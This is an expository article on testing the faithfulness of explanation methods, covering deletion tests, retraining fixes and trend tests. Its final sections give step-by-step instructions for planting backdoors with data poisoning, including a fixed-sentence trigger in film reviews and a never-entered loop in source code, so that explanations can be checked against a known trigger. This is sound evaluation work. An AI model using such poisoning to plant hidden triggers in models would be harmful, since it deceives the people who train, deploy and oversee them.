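# Testing explanation methods by gradually changing the input or the model

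## What the tests compare

An explanation method, also called an attribution method, takes a trained model and one input and gives each feature of the input an importance score, a number for how much that feature mattered to the model's prediction. A feature is any piece of the input that the method scores separately, such as a pixel of a photograph, a word of a sentence, or a column of a loan application. Engineers use these scores to find out why a model went wrong, and the scores may also reach the people affected by a model's predictions. A lender in the United States that turns down an application must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes proposals to use explanation methods to supply them. A lender that relied on inaccurate scores would give the applicant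 the wrong reasons.

The usual way to test an explanation method is to delete the high-scoring features and measure how far the prediction falls. Other tests change the input or the model in small steps and check whether the explanation changes along with the model's behavior.

### From scores to important features

A model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative might give the review "Slow at first, but by the end I loved it" a 0.92 probability of being positive. An explanation method then scores each of the ten words, perhaps giving 0.55 to "loved", 0.12 to "but", -0.20 to "slow" and values near zero to the rest. A negative score means that the word counted against the prediction. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) notes that some methods assign only non-negative scores. For an image of 32 by 32 pixels, the output is 1,024 scores, which software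 usually displays as a heat map.

Most tests need a set of important features instead of a full list of scores, so the tester sets a cut-off. He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, count a feature as important if its score is in the top 10%, and report similar results with other percentages. The 10% cut-off leaves one word of the review ("loved") and about 102 pixels of the small image. Two explanations with the same top 10% get the same result however much their other scores differ, and a feature with a strongly negative score is left out of the set.

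### The methods under test

Ten methods recur in this work. He et al. tested all ten, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the mathematics of eight. Several rely on the gradient, the rate at which the prediction changes for a tiny change in a feature.

- Saliency uses the gradient at the input itself, often without its sign.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a straight line from a baseline (an all-black image, say) to the input, and multiplies each average by the distance the feature moved.
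- SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients.
- SmoothGrad-Squared squares those gradients before averaging them.
- Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared does the same with Integrated Gradients scores in place of plain gradients.
- VarGrad computes the variance of the gradients over the noisy copies.
- DeepLIFT compares the activity of each unit in the network with its activity on a reference input, and passes the differences back to the features.
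- Occlusion slides a patch across the input and records how far the prediction falls at each position.
- LIME alters the input at random many times, fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions, and uses that model's weights as scores.
- Kernel SHAP also fits a linear model, but weights the samples so that the result estimates Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players.

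The choice among them can matter a great deal. Integrated Gradients computes, for feature $i$ of input $x$ with baseline $x'$,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x;x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Sarpong and Commey use a model with a single feature, $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$, at $x=1$ with baseline 0. The output rises from 0 to about 0.993 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, but the curve is nearly flat at $x=1$, where its gradient is only 0.034. Saliency therefore scores the feature as nearly irrelevant, even though it accounts for the entire change in output. Integrated Gradients gives it the full 0.993.

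Explanation methods also disagree on real models. A study by He and colleagues applied Saliency, Integrated Gradients and LIME to a model that looks for security flaws in program code. For the function name "wcscpy" in one snippet, one method gave a positive score, another a negative score and the third a score near zero. Sarpong and Commey cite a larger comparison by Krishna and colleagues, covering six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

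Researchers often divide explanation methods into white-box methods, which need access to the model's internals, and black-box methods, which need only its outputs. He et al. put DeepLIFT in the black-box group. Sarpong and Commey class it with the gradient and backpropagation methods, which fits better because DeepLIFT needs the activity of the network's inner units.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

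An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what the model relied on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility, a separate property, as how convincing the explanation is to people. It gives the example of a text generator that learns from explanations written by humans. The generator's output will read well, but nothing ties it to the model's actual reasoning.

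An explanation can look right to people without showing what the model relies on. He and colleagues trained an image model on airplanes pasted over coastlines and cats pasted into bedrooms. The model chose the right class 90.10% of the time when shown only the backgrounds. When shown only the airplanes and cats, it was right 58.45% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A heat map that highlighted the airplane would satisfy most viewers but misrepresent how this model classifies images.

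Stability (many papers call it robustness) concerns how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. One common measure, which Subhash and colleagues take from Yeh and colleagues, is the largest change in the explanation $E$ within a small radius $r$ of the input:

$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le r}\ \lVert E(f,x')-E(f,x)\rVert .$$

A procedure that marked the middle of every picture would get zero here, the best possible score, and explain nothing. Less extreme cases occur in practice. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, He and colleagues found that LIME and Anchors were both stable but did relatively poorly on faithfulness. Anchors returns a rule instead of scores and has a formal guarantee of stability. Conversely, Subhash and colleagues point out that where a model's output changes sharply between neighboring inputs, a faithful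 explanation may have to change sharply as well.

### Why there is no answer key

An explanation method's scores can't be checked against the correct ones, because nobody has the correct scores for a trained network. The ResNet18 that He and colleagues use, a modest image classifier, has 11,173,962 parameters, and no one can tell from these which pixels decided a given case.

Knowledge of the subject does not reveal which features a model uses. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth". It can mean the features that determine the label, such as the shape of an airplane, or the features that influence the model, which may include the sea behind the airplane. Faithfulness concerns the model, so comparing an explanation with a human annotation of the airplane does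 not measure it.

A tester can try to measure a part's influence directly by removing the part $S_j$ from the input and recording the change in the output, $g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$. But in natural data, the removed part has to be replaced with something, and the replacement can itself affect the output. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this problem with artificial data, building on the FunnyBirds images of Hesse and colleagues. These are computer-generated birds assembled from beaks, wings and other parts, so the software can draw the same bird without wings and leave no gap in the image. This provides correct values to check explanations against, but only for a model trained on artificial data. A method that does well there may still do badly on the model a tester cares about.

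Even when the model is completely known, there may be no single list of correct scores. Sarpong and Commey take $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients gives each feature one half. With the baseline $(1,0)$, it gives $x_1$ zero and $x_2$ one. Both results are correct; they differ because the input is compared with a different baseline in each case. Most tests therefore only check for some consequence that faithful scores should have.

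### Deletion-based tests

A deletion-based test removes the important features, or keeps only those, and measures how the prediction changes. He and colleagues use three versions. Here, $F_t(X)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the target label $t$ on input $X$, and $\hat X$ denotes the important features of $X$. The symbols $\ominus$ and $\oplus$ mean subtraction and addition feature by feature.

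The reduction test takes the important features out of the input:

$$\rho_{\text{red}} = F_t(X \ominus \hat X) - F_t(X).$$

A good explanation should give a strongly negative result. For example, if the probability for the film review falls from 0.92 to 0.55 without "loved", $\rho_{\text{red}}$ is -0.37.

The synthesis test starts from a blank input $X'$, an all-black image, and puts only the important features on it:

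$$\rho_{\text{syn}} = F_t(X' \oplus \hat X) - F_t(X').$$

The augmentation test adds them to an input $X''$ that belongs to another class:

$$\rho_{\text{aug}} = F_t(X'' \oplus \hat X) - F_t(X'').$$

Adding the important pixels of a cat to a picture of a truck should raise the probability of "cat". In both tests, a larger positive number is better.

Work on language models uses measures closely related to the first two tests. Comprehensiveness, which Shanklin and colleagues take from DeYoung and colleagues, is the reduction score with its sign reversed. Sufficiency is $F_t(X)$ minus the probability when only the chosen words remain, so a low value is good. If sufficiency and the synthesis test use the same blank, their scores add up to a constant for a given input, so they rank any two explanations of that input in the same order.

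Removing features and keeping them can give opposite results. If a review contains both "loved" and "superb", and either word is enough for the model, an explanation that names only "loved" scores very well on sufficiency. It scores very badly on comprehensiveness, because "superb" preserves the prediction when "loved" is removed. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for some model and input, the two measures give their best scores to opposite explanations. A single deletion score therefore depends on which test was chosen as well as on the quality of the explanation.

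On easy data, these tests separate good explanations from bad. For handwritten digits, He and colleagues found that removing the top tenth of pixels according to Integrated Gradients lowered the probability by 58.09 percentage points, compared with 1.02 for random pixels. But the model did not see digits with a tenth of their pixels missing during training, and its output on such out-of-distribution inputs may be erratic. On harder images, deleting random features can lower the prediction as much as deleting the important ones, or more, which He and colleagues call random dominance.

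### Trend tests

In a deletion-based test the explanation decides what happens to the input. A trend test takes that decision away from it. The tester first fixes a series of models and inputs,

$$(M_0,X_0),\ (M_1,X_1),\ \dots,\ (M_n,X_n),$$

in which the model, the input or both change a little at each step. At every step the tester records the model's behavior as one number $m_i$: a predicted probability, a loss (the size of the model's error) or a change in loss. These numbers form the model curve. The tester also runs the explanation method at every step and reduces each explanation to one number $e_i$, which gives the explanation curve. The score is a measure of agreement between the curves,

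$$\rho = A\big((m_0,\dots,m_n),\,(e_0,\dots,e_n)\big).$$

He et al., who named trend tests, use the Pearson correlation for $A$. It measures how closely two series follow a straight-line relation, on a scale from -1 to 1, regardless of their levels. The tester applies every explanation method to the same series and can choose one whose inputs the model has learned to handle.

The hard part is finding a change whose effect on a faithful explanation the tester can predict. A method by He and colleagues creates such a change with a backdoor, a response deliberately trained into a model and set off by a pattern in the input called the trigger. For CIFAR-10, they used a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the lower right corner as the trigger. Triggered pictures made up 5% of the training data, and the model learned to assign them all to one fixed class. After training, it did so for 99.6% of triggered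 pictures and kept its 95.0% accuracy on clean ones.

The tester now knows roughly where a faithful explanation should point, and trigger coverage measures how much of the trigger an explanation marks. The coverage at step $i$ is $|o_i|/|t|$, where $t$ is the set of trigger features and $o_i$ is the subset that the explanation marks as important. An explanation that marks 12 of the 16 white pixels has a coverage of 0.75. Marking 10% of all features at random, the usual cut-off, would give an average coverage of about 0.10 at every step. This reasoning assumes, as He and colleagues state, that the model has learned at least some of the trigger's features. If the model used only one edge of the square, a faithful explanation would mark only that edge and look incomplete.

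Two of the three tests require the backdoor. The partial-trigger test (PTT) keeps the model fixed and adds the trigger to the input piece by piece. The evolving-model-with-backdoor test (EMBT) keeps the triggered input fixed and runs through checkpoints, copies of the model saved at successive points while it learns the backdoor. The evolving-model test (EMT) also uses checkpoints, but from ordinary training with no trigger. It relies on the assumption that the set of important features should stabilize as the loss does. This is weaker evidence, because a stable set of features could still be the wrong one.

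Researchers were changing models step by step before this kind of test had a name. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues reset a network's layers to random values one after another, starting from the last, and checked whether the explanations changed. Subhash and colleagues describe the procedure, and He and colleagues count it among the work closest to their own. A tester can also gradually change a property of the input that people would recognize, such as the apparent age of a face, and track how the prediction and the explanation change.

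| Test | What the tester changes | What the tester records from the model | Part the explanation plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction | The input loses its important features | Change in the target label's probability | Selects the features to remove |
| Synthesis | A blank input gains the important features | Change in the target label's probability | Selects the features to add |
| Augmentation | An input of another class gains the important features | Change in the target label's probability | Selects the features to add |
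| Partial-trigger test (PTT) | The share of the trigger present in the input | Probability of the backdoor's target label | Trigger coverage at each step |
| Evolving-model-with-backdoor test (EMBT) | The model, over checkpoints while it learns the backdoor | Probability of the backdoor's target label | Trigger coverage at each checkpoint |
| Evolving-model test (EMT) | The model, over checkpoints of ordinary training | Change in loss between neighboring checkpoints | Share of important features that changed |
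| Weight randomization | The model's layers, reset to random values in turn | No model curve in the original version | Difference from the explanation of the intact model |
| Property change | One meaningful property of the input, by degrees | Prediction at each step | Change in the explanation at each step |

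## Checking whether a deletion test can be trusted

Before relying on a deletion test, a tester should repeat it with features chosen at random. Random features make a poor explanation, so deleting them should lower the prediction much less than deleting the features an explanation method picked. If deleting random features lowers the prediction just as much, a large drop in the prediction is not evidence that the explanation is faithful.

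In an example from He and colleagues, their model for finding security flaws gave one snippet of code a 100% probability of being vulnerable. When they deleted the 20% of words with the highest Saliency scores, the probability fell by 72.33 percentage points. Deleting the words that Integrated Gradients picked, many of them different, lowered it by 72.39 points. Deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88.13 points, so by this test the random choice was the best explanation of the three.

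### Random deletion on whole datasets

He and colleagues also ran the reduction test on three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and Tiny ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes. In the table below, the three deletion columns show how much the target label's probability falls after the chosen tenth of the pixels is deleted. The last column shows how much it rises in the synthesis test, which keeps only those pixels. All figures are in percentage points.

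| Pixels chosen by | Deleted, MNIST | Deleted, CIFAR-10 | Deleted, Tiny ImageNet | Kept alone, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.02 | 64.58 | 67.35 | 0.22 |
| Saliency | 20.81 | 53.11 | 68.46 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 58.09 | 51.37 | 67.25 | 1.94 |
| Occlusion | 75.71 | 40.63 | 63.55 | 4.82 |
| Kernel SHAP | 62.74 | 30.03 | 43.03 | 15.26 |
| LIME | 62.26 | 27.15 | 43.01 | 13.10 |

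On MNIST, all ten methods did more damage than random deletion, and Occlusion did the most. On CIFAR-10, random deletion did more damage than any of the ten. On Tiny ImageNet, only Saliency did more damage than random deletion, by about one point. Random deletion still did more damage when He and colleagues deleted fewer pixels, trying fractions from 2% to 10%.

The wide gap on MNIST is probably due in part to the images, which are mostly black background. Deletion turns a pixel black, so deleting random pixels usually changes nothing. In the augmentation test, however, random pixels scored 16.65 on MNIST and beat six of the ten methods. Testers should therefore run the random control for every test and every dataset, including the easy ones.

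### How many altered inputs are out of distribution

He and colleagues think random dominance probably occurs because deletion produces out-of-distribution inputs. To check, they ran a detector of unusual images on CIFAR-10. It flagged 10.15% of the original test images, which serves as the false-alarm rate. It flagged 64.24% of images after the reduction test, 58.66% after the augmentation test, and 99.99% after the synthesis test.

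These rates show that most of the altered images look unusual, but not that the model's predictions on them are wrong. A higher rate also did not mean more random dominance, so a tester needs to measure both. Almost all the images in the synthesis test were flagged, yet all ten methods beat the random choice, though mostly by only a few points. The reduction test produced fewer flagged images, but the random choice won.

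It would also help to compute the rate separately for each way of choosing pixels. He and colleagues give one rate per test. If a detector flagged 80% of the images missing random pixels but only 40% of those missing the pixels LIME chose, the random choice would have an advantage unrelated to what the model relies on.

### Scattered pixels and compact regions

One likely source of such an advantage is the shape of the mask, the set of deleted pixels. Networks such as ResNet18 build their features from small windows, often 3 by 3 pixels. If the test deletes a random tenth of a 32 by 32 image, about 102 pixels, a window has a $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$ chance of containing no deleted pixels, so about 61% of windows are altered. A single 10 by 10 square removes nearly as many pixels but alters 144 of the 1,024 windows, or 14%. Scattered deletion alters more than four times as many windows, whether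 or not the deleted pixels matter to the prediction.

The CIFAR-10 figures fit this account. LIME scores whole patches of an image, and it came last when the test deleted the pixels it chose. When the test kept only those pixels, it came second to Kernel SHAP, whose results resemble LIME's throughout. A compact mask would produce both results, since it destroys little local detail when deleted and preserves a lot when kept. But Occlusion also works with patches, and on Tiny ImageNet it had the third-highest deletion score of the ten methods. Redundancy could also explain LIME's results, if LIME finds features that are enough for the prediction but the remaining features can support it without them. He and colleagues did not vary the shape of the mask, so their figures don't show which explanation is right.

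Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025) come closer to a direct test in *F-Fidelity*. They mixed random noise into the scores from Grad-CAM, an explanation method that highlights broad regions of an image, at six levels from none to all noise. More noise makes the explanation worse and also scatters the pixels it selects. A sound test should give lower scores as the noise increases, so the rank correlation between noise level and test score should be -1. On CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, plain deletion gave +0.81, so the noisier explanations mostly scored better. The correlation was -0.68 for SmoothGrad-Squared, which scores pixels individually. But it was -0.97 for Grad-CAM on Tiny ImageNet, so scattering the selected pixels doesn't always mislead the test.

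Mask shape can distort comparisons between explanation methods, as well as comparisons with random pixels, because the methods' masks also differ in shape. If scattered masks do more damage, the test favors Saliency over LIME even when LIME has found the right pixels, and the ranking of methods becomes partly a ranking of how scattered their masks are.

A better control keeps each mask's shape but changes its position, for instance by shifting the mask or using one made for another image. If the mask in its proper place lowers the prediction much more than the displaced masks do, the method has found something relevant. This control does not fully fix comparisons between methods. On CIFAR-10, the random mask already lowered the probability by 64.58 points, so a scattered mask has little room to do better than its own control.

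### Retraining on the altered data

Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019 to remove the out-of-distribution problem by retraining. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), runs the explanation method on every training, validation and test image, deletes the highest-scoring pixels from each, trains a new model on the modified images, and measures its accuracy. A large loss of accuracy counts in favor of the explanation. Because the new model was trained on images with deleted pixels, such images are no longer out of distribution for it. With ROAR, they found that many popular explanation methods did no better than random deletion.

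ROAR's main drawback is that it no longer tests the original model. If the original relied on an airplane's wings, a new model trained without wings can learn to use the tail, and its accuracy will hardly drop. This objection comes from He et al. In 2022, Rong et al. identified another problem, which they called information leakage, where the pattern of deleted pixels can reveal the class. If the airplane is deleted from every airplane picture, the new model can learn to recognize the airplane-shaped hole. In the noise experiment on Grad-CAM and CIFAR-100, ROAR did even worse than plain deletion, with a correlation of +0.99 where -1 is correct.

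*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) added an objection about the sign of the scores. ROAR deletes features from the highest score downward, so if it deletes 90% of them, the remaining tenth contains the features with the most negative scores, which may still carry a lot of information about the class.

A feature can receive a negative score even though it supports the class. Suppose a model chooses between "hawk" and "eagle", and without the beak it gives both a raw score of 0, so each has a probability of 0.50. A hooked beak adds 1 to the raw score for "hawk" and 2 to that for "eagle". The probability of "hawk" falls to $e^1/(e^1+e^2)\approx 0.27$. The beak is evidence for a hawk but stronger evidence for an eagle, so its score for "hawk" is negative. ROAR then deletes beaks from the eagle pictures, where they score highly, and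 leaves them in the hawk pictures. In the altered data a beak identifies a hawk almost perfectly, so the retrained model does well even though the explanation was right. Cai and colleagues prove, under stated conditions, that deletion makes such shared features more informative about the class.

They tested two remedies. One deletes features in order of the absolute value of their scores. The other keeps the highest-scoring features and deletes the rest before retraining. With 90% of the features deleted on the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL10, Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all scored worse than random under the original ROAR. Integrated Gradients ranked first of the three on STL10 and last on MNIST. Under the keep-and-retrain version, it ranked first on all three datasets.

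Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that the remedy works, since theory favors Integrated Gradients. That argument is partly circular, because such a test is meant to find out whether the theory holds for a given model. In their own tests on Swin, a transformer image model, Integrated Gradients did barely better than random. They attributed this to weaknesses in the method and did not count it against the test.

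Retraining is also slow. Zheng and colleagues timed ROAR at 7,378 seconds for two explanation methods on Tiny ImageNet, and each further method would add about an hour. Cai and colleagues cut the time by retraining only the last layer of the existing model. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training passes, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so the result depends more on the model the tester wants to explain.

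### Fine-tuning on random masks

Zheng and colleagues prepare the model for missing features without involving any explanation method. Their test, F-Fidelity, works as follows.

1. Copy the model and train the copy further on inputs with up to 10% of their features masked at random. Because the masks don't depend on an explanation, they can't leak the class.
2. Take the $s$ highest-scoring features of a test input and delete a random share of them, half by default, but never more than 10% of the whole input.
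3. Repeat this 50 times for each input and average the loss of accuracy.

For an input with $n$ features, the share deleted in step 2 is

$$\alpha = \min\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ \frac{0.1\,n}{s}\right).$$

In an image of 1,024 pixels, if an explanation marks 102 pixels, the test deletes 51 of them. If it marks 512, the default share would be 256, but the limit reduces the number deleted to 102. A companion score measures the effect of deleting low-scoring features in the same way, which should cause little loss if the explanation is good.

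The next table shows how well several models cope with random masking before and after fine-tuning. The last two columns give the correlation between noise and score, where -1 is correct. The noisy explanations come from SmoothGrad-Squared for the images and Integrated Gradients for the other data. Boiler contains machine sensor readings, and SST2 contains sentences from film reviews.

| Model and data | Accuracy, no masking | Accuracy, 10% masked | Same after fine-tuning, 10% masked | Plain deletion | F-Fidelity |
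|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.23% | 41.81% | 72.97% | -0.68 | -1.00 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 50.25% | 39.87% | 47.30% | -0.94 | -1.00 |
| LSTM, Boiler | 80.14% | 61.53% | 73.19% | -0.98 | -1.00 |
| Convolutional network, Boiler | 82.22% | 57.92% | 63.89% | -1.00 | -1.00 |
| LSTM, SST2 | 82.45% | 79.82% | 79.24% | -1.00 | -1.00 |
| Transformer, SST2 | 80.85% | 73.28% | 78.90% | -0.94 | -1.00 |

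The ResNet lost 31 points of accuracy when a tenth of the pixels were deleted, and fine-tuning recovered almost all of them. The LSTM for film reviews lost fewer than three points even without fine-tuning, and plain deletion already ranked its explanations perfectly. F-Fidelity did less well on the hard case from CIFAR-100. With Grad-CAM it gave -0.60, far better than plain deletion's +0.81 but well short of a perfect -1. With LayerCAM, a similar method, it gave only -0.26.

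Fine-tuning may not be the main source of the improvement. Zheng and colleagues also ran an earlier test, R-Fidelity, which deletes a random share of the important features but doesn't fine-tune the model. It matched F-Fidelity's -1.00 for SmoothGrad-Squared on CIFAR-100 and for both kinds of explanation on Tiny ImageNet, but did clearly worse with Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, scoring +0.20. The matching scores make sense if the shape of the mask matters, since deleting a random half of a compact region leaves scattered holes. Testers who can't change the model can still use R-Fidelity.

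The experiment compares an explanation with noisier versions of itself, so a perfect result does not prove that the test would rank LIME and Saliency correctly. The claim that F-Fidelity's altered inputs resemble those the copy trained on is also not fully supported, because the 10% limit controls how many pixels are deleted but not how close together they are. In training, the deleted pixels are spread over the whole image, whereas the test can delete half the pixels of one small region.

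Fine-tuning takes far less time than ROAR when there are many methods to compare. For the same two methods on Tiny ImageNet, F-Fidelity took 4,026 seconds, including 2,925 seconds of fine-tuning that the tester does only once. At those rates, ten methods would take a little over two hours with F-Fidelity and about ten hours with ROAR.

A different drawback is that the explanations come from the original model while the deletions are made on the fine-tuned copy, which may behave differently. Fine-tuning lowered the vision transformer's accuracy on unmasked images from 50.25% to 46.91%, and raised the convolutional network's accuracy on Boiler from 82.22% to 86.39%. Zheng and colleagues found that masking more features during fine-tuning makes the copy more robust but reduces its agreement with the original.

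This trade-off comes from the definition of faithfulness. Measuring how much a pixel mattered means asking what the model would do without it, but ordinary training never teaches a model to handle missing pixels, so its output in that case is an accident of training. Training on masked inputs gives the question a sensible answer, but only for the new model and the kind of masking it learned to handle. A result from a repaired deletion test should therefore specify the intervention, for example by stating that the explanation is faithful with respect to random masking of up to 10% of the pixels but may not be with respect to blurring or larger holes.

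### Less detectable replacement values

Another fix is to fill in the deleted pixels more carefully, which avoids the computation needed to retrain the model. ROAD (remove and debias), which Rong and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces each deleted pixel with a noisy average of its neighbors. The filled image looks more natural than one with black holes, and the mask's location is harder for a model to detect, which reduces information leakage.

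Cai and colleagues object that most explanation methods measure importance against a particular baseline. If Integrated Gradients uses a black baseline but the deletion test fills the removed pixels with nearby colors, the method may score badly even if it correctly measured importance against black.

The fill can also restore the information that the test is supposed to remove. Suppose a model recognizes airplanes by the blue sky, and a faithful explanation marks scattered pixels of sky. If those pixels are deleted and filled in from their neighbors, which are also blue, the image still shows a blue sky. The prediction stays high, and the explanation appears to have failed.

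### Differences between classes

No replacement value is neutral for every class. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) studied deletion on time series such as sensor readings, where the usual replacement is zero. They suggest that a classifier may learn to associate zeros with one of its classes. Replacing important readings with zero would then strengthen a prediction of that class, even if the explanation had correctly identified those readings as important. They cite an earlier comparison of 16 replacement strategies in which, for most datasets, at most about 60% of the samples ever changed their predicted label.

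He and colleagues saw something similar in their security models. Random deletion often turned a "malicious" or "vulnerable" prediction into a normal one, but setting features to zero did not turn normal inputs into suspicious ones. In their Android data, zero stands for an instruction that does nothing. Deleting any part of a malicious program may make it look harmless, which could also explain why random deletion did so well on the code snippet at the start of this section.

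Baer and colleagues tested five explanation methods on four datasets and two types of network. They measured the gap between deleting the least important readings first and deleting the most important first, on a scale from -1 to 1 where higher is better. The strategies for replacing deleted readings that had the best average results often had the largest differences between classes. A tester who picks the strategy with the biggest average effect may therefore be picking the one that interacts most with the model's biases.

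Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the average. For two classes with mean scores $D_0$ and $D_1$, the adjusted score at full penalty is

$$D_{\text{adj}} = \bar D - \tfrac{1}{2}\lvert D_1 - D_0\rvert .$$

If an explanation method scores 1 on one class and 0 on another of equal size, its average score is 0.5 but its adjusted score is 0. The penalty shows that the class scores differ but not why, since the method could really be worse at explaining one class. Reporting the score for each class and trying a second replacement value is more informative. If a different class scores lower with the second value, the replacement is the more likely cause.

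### The right output for a different reason

All of these repairs rely only on the model's output. Zhang and McMillan (2025) show in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* that an explanation can control the output without reflecting how the model reached its original prediction. They built an explanation method that directly optimizes its score on the insertion test, a gradual version of the synthesis test that adds pixels in order of importance. It got the highest insertion scores of the methods they compared, but its heat maps were fragmented and noisy.

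They then looked at channels, the feature detectors in a late layer of the network. For each original image, they switched off the channels that supported the prediction, one by one, until its probability had halved. They then reran the insertion test with those channels still off. On convolutional networks, about 79% to 82% of the insertion score remained. The chosen pixels had led the network to the right class mostly through features that the original prediction did not depend on.

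Optimizing directly against the test is an extreme case, and ordinary methods such as Saliency don't do it. The result matters most for methods that try out masks and keep those that give the best output. Retraining and fine-tuning can't rule the problem out, because both change the network's internal features and then measure only its accuracy. A tester who needs to know whether an explanation follows the original computation has to intervene inside the network as well.

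### When a deletion test is enough

Zheng and colleagues recommend masking 5% and 10% of the input at random and checking how far the model's accuracy falls. If it falls only a little, they consider plain deletion good enough, but they give no threshold. In their results, plain deletion worked perfectly for the film-review LSTM, which lost 2.6 points at 10% masking, and slightly less well for the two transformers, which lost 8 and 10. A limit of about three points is cautious, although it is based on very few models. Combining this limit with the other checks gives the following rule.

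1. Use plain deletion if the model loses no more than about three points of accuracy with 10% of its input masked, and if the explanations clearly beat both random features and displaced copies of their own masks in every class.
2. If the model fails that check, fine-tune a copy on random masks. The copy should keep its accuracy under masking and agree with the original on nearly all unmasked inputs. Then add increasing amounts of noise to a good explanation of each kind under comparison, and confirm that the scores fall in order. If they do, the repaired test is enough to compare explanation methods under that kind of masking.
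3. Use a trend test if fine-tuning is impossible, if the copy behaves differently from the original, if the noisy explanations come out in the wrong order, or if no replacement value works for all classes. Trend tests can rank the same methods differently, so the tester should settle on this rule before seeing any rankings.

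## Adding a planted trigger to the input piece by piece

The partial-trigger test (PTT) needs only one model with a backdoor, and it doesn't need saved checkpoints, so it is a good trend test to try first. If the model's score for the backdoor's target label rises as the tester adds more of the trigger, a faithful explanation should mark more of the trigger.

### Running the test

In all their PTT experiments, He and colleagues used the same series, from 10% to 100% of the trigger in steps of 10%.

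1. Choose a trigger and a target label. Add the trigger to a small share of the training inputs, change their labels to the target label, and train a copy of the model further on the altered and normal data together.
2. Check the copy on new inputs. It should assign the target label to nearly all triggered inputs and keep its accuracy on clean ones. Leave out inputs that already belong to the target class, because they would count as successes without the trigger.
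3. Take a clean input and make ten versions of it, with 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the trigger's features.
4. Record the probability of the target label for each version. This is the model curve.
5. Run the explanation method on each version, always for the target label, and compute the trigger coverage of the top 10% of features. This is the explanation curve.
6. Compute the Pearson correlation between the two curves, then repeat with other inputs.

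The coverage in step 5 has to be a share of the whole trigger, including the part not yet added. If an explanation marks exactly the trigger pixels that are present, its coverage then rises from 0.1 to 1.0. If coverage were a share of only the trigger pixels present so far, it would be 1.0 at every step, and the Pearson correlation would be undefined because the series is constant.

In a ResNet18 example from He and colleagues, the coverage of Integrated Gradients had a correlation of 0.948 with the target label's probability. Saliency's correlation was -0.880, so it marked less of the trigger as that probability rose. The likely cause is a flat curve of the kind Sarpong and Commey describe. Once most of the trigger is present, the probability is close to 1 and a tiny change to one trigger pixel hardly moves it. Saliency may correctly measure the effect of that tiny change, but it doesn't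 identify the pixels that raised the probability.

The tester should also decide in advance whether to use the sign of the scores and which output to explain. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues tested these choices on backdoored models in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024). Saliency and similar gradient methods found more of the trigger when the tester ranked features by absolute value. These methods and the Integrated Gradients family also located the trigger better when they explained the label's raw score instead of its probability.

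### Triggers for images, text and code

The next table lists the triggers that He and colleagues used for classification. "Success" is the share of triggered inputs to which the model assigned the target label.

| Data | Trigger | Training data altered | Success | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | White square, 4 by 4 pixels | 5% | 100% | 98.0% | 98.8% |
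| CIFAR-10 | White square, 4 by 4 pixels | 5% | 99.6% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | White square, 8 by 8 pixels | 5% | 92.1% | 65.5% | 63.6% |
| Film reviews | A fixed sentence at the end | 10% | 100% | 88.60% | 89.63% |
| Source code | A loop that the program never enters | 1% | 98.54% | 91.90% | 95.87% |
| PDF files | A combination of 4 of the 135 features | 15% | 100% | 99.68% | 99.56% |
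| Android programs | 20 instructions that do nothing, at the end | 25% | 100% | 96.90% | 96.10% |

They also ran the test on a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel. They put a white square of 40 by 40 pixels on television sets and trained the model to label those sets as airplanes.

On Tiny ImageNet, the complete trigger fails on about 8% of images. The model curve for those images gives little information about the trigger, so the tester should leave them out or report them separately.

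Some of these triggers have too few parts to add in ten steps. The film-review trigger, "I have watched this movie last year", has seven words, and the trigger for PDF files has only four features. Ten steps would repeat some inputs and give them extra weight in the correlation. Adding one word or feature per step avoids this, although a correlation over four points is weak evidence.

### Choosing a trigger

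He and colleagues recommend a trigger that a backdoor detection method can recover from the trained model. They prefer a constant position, size and pattern, which make the trigger easier to recover. The trigger should also not cover the object the model normally has to recognize. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, is one suitable detection method. It searches for a small pattern that pushes inputs of any class toward one label. If the recovered pattern resembles the planted one, the tester has some evidence of what the model learned.

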